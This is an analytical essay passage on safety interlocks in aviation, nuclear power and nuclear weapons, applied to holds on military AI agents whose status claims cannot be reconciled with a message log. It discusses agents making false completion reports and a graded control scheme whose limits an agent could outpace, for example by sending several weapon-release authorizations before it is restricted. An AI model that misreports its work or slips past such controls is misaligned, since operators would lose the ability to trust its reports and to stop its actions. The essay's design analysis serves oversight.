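The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control of the jet from the pilot. It predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system first prompts the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up into a 5-G climb and then hands back control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system pulled the jet out of its dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

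The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the mission, and third to preventing collisions. According to slides published by NASA (2009), the system should maneuver the jet only when there is reasonable certainty that this won't make the situation worse. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

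This order makes sense because dangerous dives are very rare compared with normal low flying. More than 600 F-16s had Auto GCAS by 2016. Suppose each flies 200 times a year, or 120,000 flights in total, and the system saves one jet a year. If it also took over needlessly on one flight in a thousand, there would be 120 false interventions for every jet saved. Some of those would interrupt attacks or endanger other aircraft in a formation, and pilots would probably try to have the system switched off.

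The Air Force tested for both failed recoveries and needless interventions. Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If service conditions resemble the tests, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. Testers also flew low over the desert to look for needless interventions and found none on the final flight, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

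By December 2026 the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to figures from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts saves from September 2014, so the rate is about one jet a year. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 jets over the F-16's remaining service life. These totals include only successes, so they don't show how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. Still, other operators seem convinced of its value. Israel is fitting it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

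Auto GCAS can also fail if its inputs fail. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that people shouldn't simply blame the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed.

### When a machine may block

Where automatic intervention works best, the trigger is precise, engineers have tested how often the system acts wrongly, and the intervention leaves the aircraft in a safe state. The table compares the aviation systems with a hold on the guns.

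| System | What triggers it | Harm if it acts wrongly | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 lock on reversers | No weight on one or both main gears | Less runway left for braking | Nobody |
| 737 MAX sensor comparison | Readings more than 5.5 degrees apart | Pilots lose an aid they can fly without | Nobody during that flight |
| Take-off warning | Wrong flap or slat setting at take-off | A delayed take-off | The pilots |
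| Auto GCAS | Imminent crash and no reaction from the pilot | A needless climb | The pilot |
| Hold on the guns | No acknowledgement in the log | Infantry stay under fire | An officer, if the design allows it |

Software can detect a missing acknowledgement precisely, because it only has to look for one message from one unit. It can't check a claim such as "I have reviewed all the relevant intelligence" that way unless someone first lists what is relevant. But the lock at Warsaw also had a precise trigger, and its condition was a poor substitute for what the pilots needed to know. Auto GCAS responds to the approaching crash itself, whereas a missing acknowledgement is only indirect evidence that a shell will hit a helicopter. In the earlier examples, 37% of unreconciled claims were false, and a unit that had never acknowledged had a helicopter in the block a quarter of the time. On those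 figures, only about 9% of holds would prevent a hit.

No published test gives the false-halt rate for a military agent's status claims, but it should be fairly easy to measure. A headquarters whose agents make 1,000 claims a day would collect more trials in two days than the Auto GCAS program did in its flight tests. If 95% of the claims were true, that would be enough to measure a false-halt rate of 8% to within about one percentage point. Only about 100 of the claims would be false, so the miss rate would be less certain. Staff would also have to repeat the test under jamming, and again whenever they changed the model. An F-16 can keep the same collision software for years, but the Department of War wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release. A new model could easily change the share of claims that are false, though it wouldn't alter the gaps in the message log.

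Whether a hold is safe depends on the mission, as the planned raid and the artillery case showed. Similarly, an aircraft can wait before it starts its take-off run, but not once it is moving at 170 knots on a wet runway.

Aircraft designers tie each safety device to a phase of flight. The take-off warning works only on the ground, and the 737 MAX starts comparing its sensors only after the crew has retracted the flaps. A headquarters could similarly use an interlock while planning a mission and switch to an advisory flag once troops are under fire. But something has to signal the change, as the relay did on the MD-82. If that signal is another agent's report, a false report that troops are under fire would remove the interlock from a mission that could have waited.

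## Precedents from nuclear power and nuclear weapons

A control-room light at a nuclear power station is a closer parallel to an agent's false completion report than any of the aviation devices. The light showed operators that a valve had received a signal to close, but the valve was open.

### The light at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania kept its reactor's cooling water under high pressure so that it wouldn't boil. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps in another part of the plant stopped, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down within about ten seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

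The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. In the artillery case, the equivalent mistake would be reading "closure order sent" as "airspace closed".

The operators had some reason to trust the light, because relief valves usually closed. *Comments On Safety / Relief Valve Position Monitors* (Renberger, 1980) cites five known failures to close properly in about 230 openings at reactors of this general type, so a light like this one would have been right about 98% of the time. There was about one failure for every 40 years of reactor operation, so an operator could easily have spent a whole career without seeing one.

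Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps started automatically and pushed about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, and its level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into it, even as the system lost water. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

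The operators concluded there was too much water. They stopped one emergency pump about four and a half minutes into the accident and another one six minutes later, according to NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). They soon restarted a pump, but the flow stayed too low for long periods, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck-open valve if the operators had not cut back the flow.

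Other instruments contradicted the light. After 15 minutes, a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge, because steam was still pouring in. Software that compared the "valve closed" indication with the tank's pressure could have found the contradiction about two hours before anyone shut off the leak.

It is less clear that a flag would have helped. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell far behind and at one point jammed. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that valves on the backup water supply were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other for eight minutes.

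The accident is better evidence for a block, but one that stops staff from overriding an automatic safety action. The automatic system responded correctly, and operators who believed a false status indication overrode it. The President's Commission did not blame only the operators. Their training was poor, and operators at the Davis-Besse plant had made a similar mistake in 1977 after a relief valve stuck open. The manufacturer and the NRC investigated that incident, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done.

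### What changed after the accident

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told plants with reactors from the same manufacturer to make sure operators did not override automatic safety actions. If low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators could turn them off only after the low-pressure pumps had taken over and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes, or after the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling. If the water later came within 50 degrees of boiling, operators had to restart the pumps.

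This rule still allows an override, but only on evidence specified in advance. A headquarters could likewise let the fires officer release the guns once she has heard from the helicopter unit by radio or seen an empty block on radar, but not on the basis of a second report from the same agent.

The light also needed replacing. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* concludes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for a valve's position. NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that the action plan after the accident called for all plants to show the position of these valves in the control room. One way to do this is to listen for escaping steam, which is much louder than the normal background. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors attached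 to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe for this purpose. Such a sensor produces an execution record of the effect, whatever signal the valve received.

Utilities disagreed with the regulator about how good these monitors had to be. Renberger, who wrote for a utility in Washington State, wanted a direct indication and an alarm if a valve stayed open for more than 30 seconds. But he thought the strictest equipment standards were too expensive and unnecessary, because operators could also use pressure and water-level readings. His argument is fair if operators understand those readings, but the operators at Three Mile Island had them and drew the wrong conclusion.

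### How a reactor shuts itself down

An unplanned automatic reactor shutdown is called a *trip*. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual, explains how one American design triggers a trip. Four separate channels, each with its own sensors, compare readings such as pressure with set limits. A channel sends a trip signal when a reading reaches its limit, and the reactor trips if any two of the four channels send one for the same measurement. A high-pressure signal from one channel and a low-flow signal from another would not trip the reactor.

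During normal operation, current holds a set of relays in position and powers magnetic coils that hold control rods above the core. When two votes interrupt the current, circuit breakers open and the coils release the rods, which fall into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. A complete loss of power to the protection system has the same effect, so the system fails closed. Losing one of its four power supplies neither causes a trip nor prevents one.

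*Appendix A to Part 50*, which sets US design criteria for nuclear reactors, requires protection systems to fail into a safe state or another state that designers can show is acceptable. It also requires that no single failure disable the protection, and that the protection be separate enough from the ordinary controls to keep working if those controls fail.

### What voting does to errors

Suppose that each channel is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. It fails to vote in 1% of real emergencies, and it votes for a trip in 1% of the moments when nothing is wrong. A real channel should do far better, but the figure makes the arithmetic easy. If the channels fail independently, two-out-of-four voting misses an emergency only when at least three channels fail, and trips needlessly when at least two vote falsely:

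missed trips = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0004%
needless trips = 1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.059%.

| Rule for tripping | Missed trips per million emergencies | Needless trips per million normal moments |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two channels | 100 | 19,900 |
| Two of three channels | 298 | 298 |
| Two of four channels | 4 | 592 |

With two channels, a rule that trips on either vote misses far fewer emergencies than a single channel but trips needlessly almost twice as often. Two-out-of-three voting greatly reduces both errors. The fourth channel is mainly for maintenance. In a three-channel system, technicians put a channel in the tripped state before testing it, so a false vote from either of the other two then shuts the reactor down. With four channels, they can bypass one and still have two-out-of-three voting. At the assumed error rate,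 a bypass makes missed trips about 75 times as common, but they remain rare.

A headquarters could apply the same arithmetic to votes that release an action instead of stopping it. In the earlier jamming example, accepting a record from either of two routes left 16% of true claims on hold and let through about 4% of false ones. With four such routes and a gate that required records from any two, 18% of true claims would be on hold and only about 0.2% of false ones would get through. This would protect far better against forgery with only slightly more false halts, but few units have four independent ways to confirm a claim.

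Independence matters more than the number of channels. Suppose that in one emergency in a thousand, a shared fault such as a bad calibration disables all four channels. Missed trips then rise from 4 to about 1,000 per million emergencies, and adding a fifth channel with the same weakness wouldn't help. The US criteria therefore call for protection that uses different measurements or different kinds of equipment where practical. According to the NRC manual, the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland has a second shutdown system that uses its own pressure sensors and cuts power to the rods at a different point.

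### What a needless shutdown costs

The average US reactor now has fewer than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year. The cost of a shutdown depends on how long the plant stays off and on the price of electricity. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor shut down for two days loses 48,000 megawatt-hours, or about half a percent of a year's output. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $2.4 million. Repairs or a heat wave could make a shutdown much more expensive.

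The President's Commission estimated that the accident at Three Mile Island would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion. Under the threshold used for the guns, p > W / L, a shutdown that costs $2.4 million is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a $1 billion accident is above

2.4 million / 1,000 million ≈ 0.24%,

or about 1 in 400. Inflation since 1979 and any harm to the public would lower the threshold further. In the artillery example it was 20%. Plant designers can therefore accept a great many needless halts for each useful one, while a headquarters under fire can't.

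### Bypasses, and Chernobyl

Technicians have to take channels out of service to test them, so the designers included a bypass. To bypass one type of trip in one channel, someone turns a key at the cabinet. Plant rules forbid bypassing the same type of trip in more than one channel at a time, and managers enforce this by making only one key available for each type. According to the NRC manual, the hardware would allow several bypasses at once if staff had more keys, so the limit depends on people controlling the keys.

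Some bypasses also end automatically. When a plant cools down, operators can bypass the trip for low steam pressure, which would otherwise go off needlessly, but the bypass ends if the pressure rises above a set value again. Another trip, for excess power, lowers its limit automatically as the reactor's power falls, but operators must press a button to raise it at each step. This is close to Oktenli's rule for a weapon's permissions. An override in a headquarters could also end automatically, covering only one fire mission and expiring once the guns have fired or the target has changed.

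Operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine disabled protections to complete a test on the night of April 25–26, 1986. The test was meant to show whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the reactor's pumps until backup generators started. The operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system. They also blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. They were running the reactor in an unstable condition, with too few control rods in the core. Its power surged and it exploded.

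In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group revised its earlier analysis of the Chernobyl accident and put much more emphasis on the reactor's design. Early Soviet accounts had mostly blamed the operators. The disconnected cooling system probably made no difference to the explosion, and plant procedures allowed some of the bypasses, so the accident was not simply a result of people switching off a safety system.

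The design flaw made the shutdown itself dangerous. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. As the rods entered from above, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, power rose sharply. An automatic shutdown at the start of the test would have moved the same rods, so the blocked signal might not have saved the reactor. Anyone who designs a hold for a military action should check whether the hold itself could cause harm. For example, stopping a convoy on an exposed bridge may be worse than letting it drive on.

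### Weapons that must always work, and never by mistake

Nuclear weapons must meet two competing requirements. They must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Failing the first requirement corresponds to a gate's false halt, and failing the second corresponds to a gate letting a forbidden action through.

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to weapons in Europe, where it worried that allied troops or terrorists might seize them. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks guard well against unauthorized use, but if the code doesn't arrive, the crew can't use a working weapon. An enemy could try to cause this by killing the people who hold the codes or cutting their communications.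 The US Navy long kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly because submarines might be out of contact in a war, and relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

Governments can give the codes to more people, which reduces the risk that weapons can't be used when ordered (a failure of "always") but increases the risk that they are used without authorization (a failure of "never"). Suppose an attack would have a 50% chance of cutting off each code holder, and each holder has a 0.1% chance of misusing the code.

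| Arrangement | No valid code gets through | Someone misuses a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 50% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five holders | 3% | 0.5% |
| Any two of five, acting together | 19% | 0.001% |

These figures are invented and assume that the holders act and fail independently. Requiring two of the five holders makes misuse extremely unlikely but leaves the weapon unusable after about one attack in five. No arrangement of these five holders eliminates both risks.

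A coded lock can't detect a false report, and neither can any other check that tests only whether an order is authorized. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the code is genuine and the lock opens.

### Two kinds of sensor and the NORAD false alarms

The main protection against a false warning is to confirm it with a different kind of sensor. US satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the ground later detect the missiles in flight. Because the two rely on different physics, something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other. This is a stronger check than the one on the Boeing 737 MAX, which compares two sensors of the same kind.

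The second sensor takes time because the radars can't see a missile until it has risen into view. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, but days or weeks in other crises.

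NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had several serious false alarms around 1980. On November 9, 1979, its screens and those at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no attack.

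On June 3, 1980, screens at command posts showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed from one post to another. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed no missiles. The false alarm recurred on June 6, and technicians traced it to a failed computer chip in communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as real attack warnings, with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip had changed some of the zeros.

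In all three cases the screen showed false data, and officers checked it against records from the sensors. The false data had entered the system downstream of the sensors, so agreement between two sources on the screen would have proved nothing. The officers had to go back to the people running the satellites and radars. A fires officer has the same problem when a radar picture and a message log agree in an agent's summary, and she should look at the originals.

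AI could create a new shared fault of this kind. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries more about AI in the surrounding intelligence, sensor and conventional systems, because errors could spread between systems and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they saw. He wants US security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Officers would then know where to look for a common source, though they still wouldn't know from the disclosure whether the assessment was right.

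### Is confirmation a block or advice?

As far as is publicly known, confirmation by two kinds of sensor is advisory. Officers compare the evidence and tell the president how confident they are that an attack is real. No device stops the president from ordering a launch when only one kind of sensor has detected missiles, or when none has. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not replace human judgment in launch decisions, but the agreement isn't binding.

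The United States therefore uses a blocking check to confirm that a launch is authorized and an advisory check to assess whether an attack is under way. Authorization suits a blocking check because the government creates it and can put it in a form that a machine can verify, such as a code. Evidence that missiles are on their way may be incomplete or wrong. If launch orders required confirmation from two kinds of sensor, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying or blinding one kind.

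An unreconciled claim in a headquarters is a question of fact, so this precedent supports using a flag. But senior officers give a nuclear alarm their full attention, while a fires officer may see dozens of flags a day. The United States also had very few serious false alarms of this kind, so officers had little chance to get used to them. The three alarms ended well, but three cases are too few to show how reliable the method is.

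### Making it safer to wait

A reactor usually has a safe state, but staff have to maintain it. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of the heat at full power. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down correctly within seconds, and all of the damage to the core happened later, from a lack of cooling. Likewise, a raid on hold for an hour may still need fuel for its aircraft and another check of its target.

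A force in contact with the enemy may have no safe state to maintain, but how much harm it suffers by waiting depends partly on preparation. For example, a country whose nuclear missile submarines can survive a first strike can wait for confirmation and still retaliate. Shanahan warns that AI able to find those submarines reliably could destroy confidence in their survival and increase the incentive to strike first. Survivable submarines therefore lower W, the harm from waiting in the earlier threshold, and losing that survivability would raise it.

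A division can lower W too, on a much smaller scale. If the infantry has dug in, six more minutes of shelling will kill fewer of them.

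## Rules between blocking and advising

Any rule for unreconciled claims has five settings: which actions the software holds, how long a hold can last, what happens when the time runs out, who may override the hold, and what evidence ends it. The strictest block holds every action that depends on the claim until the record arrives, with no time limit and no override. A flag holds no action. Headquarters staff can adjust each setting separately, so many rules are possible between these two.

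### Which actions to hold

One way to soften a block is to apply it only to lethal or irreversible actions and just flag the other unreconciled claims. In the earlier example, 121 of the 1,000 claims a day were unreconciled. If one claim in 20 leads directly to a lethal or irreversible action, and these claims fail the check as often as the rest, the headquarters has about six holds a day instead of 121, few enough for a fires officer to make a phone call about each. Under jamming it has about 21 instead of 425.

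Irreversible actions are harder to define. The convoy in the earlier example can turn around only until it reaches the mines, so an order that is reversible at nine o'clock may not be by ten. Several reversible steps can also have an irreversible effect together. An agent might move ammunition out of a depot in five small transfers, each of which staff could reverse, and leave a battalion without shells that night.

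Another option is to hold only the final step while preparation continues. Under the artillery order "at my command", crews load, aim and report that they are ready, but fire only on a separate order. If loading and aiming take two minutes, holding only the firing saves those two minutes compared with holding the whole mission. However, guns aimed at one target can't fire at another. This option also works only if everyone can tell the order to get ready from the order to fire.

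### When the time runs out

A timed hold can end in an abort, as Oktenli's pause for authorization does, or in a release. Aborting works well when there is a safe state to return to. *JP 3-52*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's publication on airspace control, notes that some drones have a preplanned response to a lost link, such as flying back to base. The guns have no similar safe state, because the infantry stays under fire if the software cancels their mission.

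But a release at expiry lets through the most suspicious claims. Suppose the fires officer calls the helicopter unit. A unit that received the closure order answers before the hold expires 80% of the time. A unit that never received it answers only 40% of the time, because the fault that stopped the order often stops the call too. If 37% of unreconciled claims are false to begin with, the share that is false among those where nobody answers is

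(0.37 × 0.6) / (0.37 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.2) = 0.222 / 0.348 ≈ 64%.

If acting on a false claim has a loss of 100, as before, firing at that point has an expected loss of 64, compared with 37 before the call. Release is then the better ending only if abandoning the mission would do more than 64 units of harm, as it might if the infantry is about to be overrun. An enemy that can jam until the timer expires can also bring about either ending, as described in the section on exploitation. A staff can avoid some of this by having the software call a second officer halfway through the hold, while there is still time to decide.

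### Who can end a hold, and on what evidence

The screen should name one officer who may release the guns and prompt her for a reason, so that investigators can later find out who decided and why. The reason is useful only if it states something the log doesn't contain, such as "heard the crews acknowledge on the brigade radio at 14:32". An officer in a hurry will soon type "operational necessity" for every hold, because it fits all of them.

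JP 3-52 has a similar arrangement for emergencies. The commander who controls the airspace can authorize departures from established procedures. He should notify the affected air defense units and airspace users beforehand, then inform the joint force commander as soon as possible. A headquarters could copy this by having the fires officer broadcast a warning on the helicopters' radio frequencies before she releases the guns. That takes seconds and might reach a crew that the closure order missed.

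Requiring two officers to agree reduces wrong releases but adds wrong refusals. Suppose each officer, working alone, would wrongly release 30% of holds on false claims and wrongly keep 10% of holds on true ones. If they judge independently, wrong releases fall to 9% and wrong refusals rise to 19%. They also have to reach each other within four minutes. If the second officer sees only the first one's typed reason, she is judging her colleague's confidence rather than checking the airspace, so the two judgments aren't independent and the rate of wrong releases will be well above 9%.

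The authority to end a hold can depend on evidence from a second source instead of rank. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a rule that allowed an override only on evidence specified in advance. Under a similar rule, a lieutenant who sees on radar that the block is empty can end the hold as safely as a general can.

### Limiting the agent instead of the action

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a graduated scheme for military AI agents. At set intervals, an agent sends its operator a summary of what it believes, what it has committed to and what it plans next, and the operator confirms or corrects it. Sahoo calls this synchronization. If the agent misses a scheduled synchronization, or the operator can't confirm the summary, the agent may take only reversible actions until the two are synchronized again.

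The checkpoint is one of six measures of how well humans control the agent. Others include how much the agent's behavior changes after a correction and how far its beliefs differ from the operator's. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest is the overall score. Above 0.8, the agent works normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, it gets more checkpoints and closer monitoring. From 0.4 to 0.6, it may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4, it needs explicit permission to do anything except protect itself and hold its position. Below 0.2, it carries out a fixed safe behavior, such as returning to base. Below 0.4, software outside the agent takes away its tools, so the agent's reasoning can't override the limit.

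Using the lowest score is cautious, but it can cause many false halts. If each of the six measures were wrongly below 0.6 for 5% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would be restricted about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

Sahoo also gives each agent an irreversibility budget to address small steps that add up. Every action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for sending an authorization to release a weapon. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask. The budget would catch the five ammunition transfers if their scores were high enough. It guards poorly against a single lethal act, because the agent pauses only after the total reaches the limit. With the budget of 5 in Sahoo's example, an agent that had the means could send three weapon-release authorizations before the agent's own score fell to 0.4 and limited it to reversible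 actions. Agents must also show their planned steps in advance, so an operator who was watching could intervene sooner.

The example follows eight surveillance drones over a contested river crossing. At minute 23 an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. At minute 28 one drone only partly obeys a correction, the score drops to 0.58, and all eight are limited to reversible actions for about five minutes. By minute 45 the score is back to 0.86. Sahoo made up the events and readings as an illustration, and writes that the measures still need calibration against real data, so nobody knows whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold.

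The agent writes the summary at each checkpoint, so an operator could confirm a summary that contains a false status claim. A headquarters could close this gap by treating an unreconciled claim as a missed checkpoint. In the artillery case, the agent could then resend the closure order and query the helicopter unit, but it couldn't pass on an order to fire, though the commander still could. Like the redesigned software on the 737 MAX, this rule restricts the machine and leaves people free to act, so it won't stop the guns if the commander has already ordered them to fire at a set time.

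### Defaults that forces already use

Air defense crews have long worked with graded rules for when information is missing. JP 3-01, the Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine on air and missile threats, defines three *weapons control statuses*. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defense or on orders from the proper authority.

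An aircraft that nobody can identify is much like an unreconciled claim. A crew may shoot at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The commander sets the status for a particular area and period, presumably according to how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how bad it would be to let an enemy through. The status can differ between weapons at the same time, and between aircraft and ballistic missiles as targets.

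Even under weapons hold, units may fire in self-defense, when waiting isn't safe. The same exception would be too broad for the artillery case. The infantry is under fire, so self-defense would always justify the mission, and the rule wouldn't protect the helicopters.

If a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, its own commander decides whether to fire, under the same rules and status as before. This arrangement also suits an interlock. When the log becomes unreachable, the decision could pass to a named officer at the guns, who would still need the evidence that the rule requires.

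In naval gunfire, *check firing* is an order to stop firing at once. According to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, instructions for a gunnery simulator, anyone who sees something unsafe can give the order, but only the person who gave it can cancel it. This makes sense because whoever saw the danger is best placed to know whether it has passed. But if software gives the order, nobody can cancel it under this rule. Each automatic hold would need a person assigned from the start to cancel it, and a deputy in case that person is unavailable.

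Airspace control has a fallback for lost communications, called *procedural control*. Under *positive control*, controllers identify and track each aircraft and direct it by radio. Under procedural control, aircraft follow orders published in advance, such as routes, altitudes and times. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021), recommends deciding beforehand how to switch to procedural control if positive control fails. Joint Publication (JP) 3-52 recounts that in the second battle of Fallujah, in November 2004, helicopters stayed at or below 5,000 feet and fixed-wing aircraft at or above 9,000 feet in a zone 30 nautical miles across.

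A procedural rule could let the guns fire without an acknowledgement from the helicopters. The day's airspace order might reserve the block for artillery between two and three o'clock and tell helicopters to stay out unless a controller clears them in. A crew that hears nothing, including one that has lost its radios, then stays out by default. But the crews must have received the day's order, and the helicopters lose that airspace for an hour even if the guns never fire. The Air Force considers procedural control less efficient than positive control but effective where there is little traffic.

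### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, although some kind of hold was in place both times.

The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the loss to March 23, while CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives March 24. According to CNAS, the Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and the electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly didn't work. The battery was in a mode that required human approval for every shot, and the operator approved this one. The Army later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question".

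Commanders then ordered crews to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that this was meant to allow a second look. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the war.

On April 2, a Patriot unit reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant the crews to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit a Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot,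 Lt. Nathan White.

Another account makes the order sound less ambiguous. According to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command said in a summary of its investigation that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, the main failure was believing a false track. CNAS supports Hawley's version but isn't a fully independent source, because it cites correspondence with him for part of the story.

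On Hawley's account, the hold failed because the officer used "Ready" to order preparation, but the machine treated it as permission to fire. A hold on the final step needs a separate order that only releases it, and the screen should show what that order will do ("guns will fire immediately"). Otherwise, an officer who only wants the artillery crews to load could fire the guns by accident.

The next rule overcorrected. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown what harm the delay would have done.

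The shootdowns were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The 18% is the better guide to whether a hold is worthwhile, because a hold applies only when a battery is about to fire.

Afterwards, an Army briefing recommended running Patriot systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A Pentagon advisory board concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy, according to SpaceNews. But a human had approved the shot at the Tornado, so manual control would have helped only if the operator had some reason to doubt the screen and some way to check it.

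### The rules in the artillery case

The table applies each rule to the guns. It assumes the helicopter unit takes ten minutes to answer a call, so guns that wait for the answer fire six minutes late. Timed holds start when the guns are due to fire. If the claim is false, two helicopters are in the block throughout that time unless the rule keeps them out.

| Rule | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
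|---|---|---|
| Block until the unit or the log confirms | Guns fire six minutes late | Guns wait and nobody is hit |
| Flag, and nobody acts on it | Guns fire on time | Shells cross an occupied block |
| Block lethal actions only | Guns fire six minutes late, while other work goes on | Guns wait, but other work may rely on the false claim |
| Three-minute hold, then release | Guns fire three minutes late | Shells cross an occupied block three minutes late |
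| Three-minute hold, then abort | Mission cancelled and shelling continues | Mission cancelled and nobody is hit |
| Override by a named officer with a reason | Guns fire on time if she knows the crews acknowledged | Guns wait unless she guesses wrong |
| Override by two officers | Guns fire on time if both agree within four minutes | Guns wait unless both are wrong |
| Release on a second source, such as radar | Guns fire on time if radar shows an empty block | Guns wait if radar detects the helicopters |
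| Hold the final step only | Guns fire six minutes late, but as soon as the answer comes | Guns wait, loaded, until the block is clear |
| Limit the agent to reversible actions | Guns fire on time on the commander's order | Shells cross an occupied block unless an officer stops them |
| Helicopters stay out unless cleared in | Guns fire on time | Nobody is hit if the crews have the day's order |

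The timed release delays the guns when the claim is true and still endangers the crews when it is false, so it is worth having only if someone uses the three minutes to find out more. The second source and the standing airspace rule can work well in both cases, but both take preparation. The second source adds information, and the airspace rule makes the missing acknowledgement matter less. An officer who knows something that isn't in the log can do equally well, but nobody can count on her knowing it.

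### Who should set the rule

An artillery commander may give too little weight to the helicopters, and an aviation commander too little to the infantry. The division commander should therefore set the rule, being responsible for both the helicopters and the infantry. Similarly, under JP 3-01, the area air defense commander sets the weapons control status for the whole force and can delegate that authority. Subordinate commanders may raise the air defense warning level in their own areas but not lower it. In the same way, a brigade could tighten the division's rule on its own authority but would have to ask before loosening it.

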